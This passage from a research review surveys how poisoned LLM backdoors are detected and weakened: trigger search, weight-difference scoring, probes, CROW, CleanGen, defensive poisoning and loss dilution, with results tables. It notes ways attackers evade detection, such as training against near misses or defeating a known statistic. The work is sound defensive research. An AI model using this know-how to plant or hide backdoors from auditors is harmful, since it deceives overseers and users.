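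A third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It combines a direct measure of refusal with a curvature score for single tokens. The score uses second derivatives of the model's output to measure how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. The team expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, whereas an ordinary string that gets past refusal would only weaken the output.

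The comparison of 42% with 0% makes the third method look somewhat better than it is, because it scans a list of single tokens while the other two have to assemble a string. The third method also depends on knowing which weights carry out the behaviour. Finding them may be feasible for refusal, which researchers have studied closely, but much harder for a slant against one company.

Knowing the behaviour's internal direction did not help by itself. In four of the six models, the size of the refusal direction was almost the same in the poisoned versions as in the clean one. *ToxScreen* concludes that a backdoor often has a different internal representation from the behaviour it produces.

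If the trigger were narrower, fewer other strings would set off the behaviour, so a string that worked would be more likely to be the actual trigger. But the trigger would also be harder to find. Graham and colleagues' automatic search, for example, found some one-word triggers but didn't find any longer ones.

Another approach is to search the model's own output for triggers. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft samples text from the suspect model, in the hope that it has memorised some of its poisoned examples, then tests recurring strings as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner may fail to find a trigger that varies with context if an attacker has also trained the model not to respond to near misses.

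*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the sampling step on a trigger based on meaning, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the fourth book's title and would not have activated the behaviour. The researchers' detection score ranked it second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A tester who followed up on that question could have found the trigger, but would first have had to pick the question out from the unrelated texts.

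### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, and without knowing what the planted behaviour is or whether there is one. The tester needs the suspect's base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of it.

The idea is that fine-tuning a model to react to a particular token must change how its early layers process that token. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method computes:

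σ(k) = the average size of ΔW · x(k)

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. The vector x(k) is the token's input to that matrix in the base model, and the average covers several matrices in one layer. The second line compares σ(k) with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) over pairs of clean models. The method takes each token's highest z over the early layers and returns the token with the largest value, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

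The second line is needed because every fine-tune of a base model affects some tokens more than others. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In a small comparison, the standardised score found the trigger in all three cases, while the raw score found it in none.

Khilar finalized the procedure, then tested it on backdoors that were mostly built afterwards. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, made from six trigger phrases in two small models, the top token was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" for "Quartz ledger:".

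The training data for these backdoors included near misses with correct answers. These counter-examples should narrow the condition, but they did not hide the trigger and may have made it easier to find. Most of the decoys borrow a word from the trigger, so "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six training prefixes, whereas "tally" occurs in one. A statistic that partly reflected how often a word appeared in training would therefore also rank the trigger's words first. Clean models trained on the same six prefixes, with correct answers throughout, would control for word frequency. The method also worked with clean models from an unrelated task, but these would not control for the frequency of words in the six prefixes.

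A tester can use the same scores to detect a backdoor without identifying its trigger, by comparing the model's highest z with the highest value found in clean models. At first, this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusual learning rate. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in the same run. With only six clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

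The method has only worked on models of up to half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC (the chance that it ranks a poisoned model above a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. An attacker who knows how Khilar's statistic works can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Whether the tester must know the behaviour

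Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor, one that preserves the model's abilities and normal behaviour, without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They reason that a model with any other kind of backdoor would fail an ordinary audit and never enter use. On this view, over-triggering mainly helps testers catch attackers whom an ordinary audit would have caught anyway.

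They give two reasons. The first is that models contain countless harmless conditions that work much like backdoors. For example, if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. A test for all conditional behaviour would flag these too, so it would produce many false alarms. The second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

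Khilar's results show that the second reason does not always hold. The backdoored models answered ordinary questions about as well as clean ones, yet their weights contained evidence of the trigger.

The first reason holds up better. Subtracting a trusted model's weights removes the conditions the base model already had, including the one about Spanish, but not harmless conditions that a developer added in fine-tuning, such as a tag that asks for short answers. A weight-based test would probably flag that tag too, and the tester would have to decide whether it was malicious.

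Knowing the behaviour also helps a tester confirm a suspected trigger. Khilar says someone who recovers "ledger" could confirm the backdoor in minutes by testing likely completions. But the tester has to try them on questions that contain a wrong guess and notice that the model now agrees with it. If the planted behaviour were a mild slant on one topic, the tester could have the exact trigger and still see nothing wrong.

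The objection is also much stronger for other kinds of trigger. The weight-based method ranks single tokens, so it has no obvious way to identify a trigger that is a topic or a task. It also would not help if the poison entered during pretraining and there were no clean base model to subtract.

Theory gives some support to both sides. Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can, in certain kinds of network, hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of those weights. Khilar also cites an argument that this does not carry over to poisoned data, because a tester with the weights can reconstruct any condition that a model can learn from examples. In three other formal analyses, detection gets easier the more often the model's behaviour deviates, so over-triggering helps a tester.

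### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

Some defences don't need to know the trigger, so they don't search for it. Das and colleagues tested two existing ones, CROW and CleanGen, on their slanted versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, including those made by virtual prompt injection.

CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer, because triggered prompts tend to disturb this consistency. According to the paper's abstract, both defences can mitigate the backdoors, but the results for CROW against virtual prompt injection do not support this. The average negativity score was 0.37 before CROW and 0.39 after, compared with 0.13 for the original model. When all the training data were poisoned, negativity towards OpenAI rose from 0.49 to 0.58.

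CROW worked much better on two other attacks that also used topics as triggers, lowering their averages to 0.12 and 0.16. A topic trigger alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. CROW also substantially reduced the models' scores on a general knowledge benchmark.

CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with one from the trusted model. This brought the slant closer to the original level with little loss of general ability, but it doubled the computation. The test was unusually favourable because the trusted model was the exact original from which Das and colleagues had made the slanted ones. A defender who had that model could often use it instead.

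CleanGen acts while the model is answering, so a rare trigger doesn't protect the attacker from it. Nor does a rare trigger protect against probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that did this with an AUC above 0.99, although some were built from examples that did not contain the trigger. Those results come from models deliberately built for testing, and a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not show the same signs.

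Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, base a defence on a model's tendency to treat different triggers alike. It is for developers who control training but suspect that someone has poisoned the data. The developer first adds a second set of backdoors, in which four short letter strings each produce a sequence of random words. The examples that teach these backdoors replace 4% of the training data. The developer hopes the model will come to represent the attacker's trigger and the new triggers in the same way.

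The developer then trains the model further on 128 clean examples, with and without the added triggers. This stage rewards normal answers and makes them more likely than the random words when an added trigger is present. If the model treats all the triggers alike, this should also disable the attacker's backdoor.

The table shows how often Llama2-7B gave the rude replies that the attacker wanted, on 218 test prompts:

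| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Clean training only | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare string | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| grammatical form | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The results for Qwen3-8B were similar, though the share of ordinary instructions it answered properly fell by one to six percentage points relative to the undefended model. The developer's triggers did not resemble a grammatical form or a writing style, so the protection extended beyond the strings used in training. But these were ordinary backdoors, and the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data. If an attacker had used counter-examples to teach the model a narrow condition, the model might keep that trigger separate from the developer's, and the second stage might then leave the backdoor intact. Testing the defence on such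 a backdoor would show how much the defence depends on loose conditions.

A much simpler change to training also weakened the attacks in *PoisonForge*. Developers often compute the training loss only on the response, so that the model learns to write answers and not prompts. When Sun and colleagues computed it on all tokens, the average attack success rate over three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%:

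| Model | Loss on responses only | Loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The ten poisoned examples contained about 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens, or 1.8%. If the loss is computed only on responses, their share of the tokens included in it can be much larger, because many ordinary tasks have long prompts and short answers. For example, if the 1,000 clean answers averaged 30 tokens each, the poisoned examples would supply up to 9% of the response tokens.

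Weakening a backdoor can also make it harder to find. If the backdoor in Qwen-2-7B succeeded 37.1% of the time, a tester who already suspected the poetry task would need about seven poems to have a 95% chance of seeing the planted entity. At a success rate of 4.4%, the tester would need 67.
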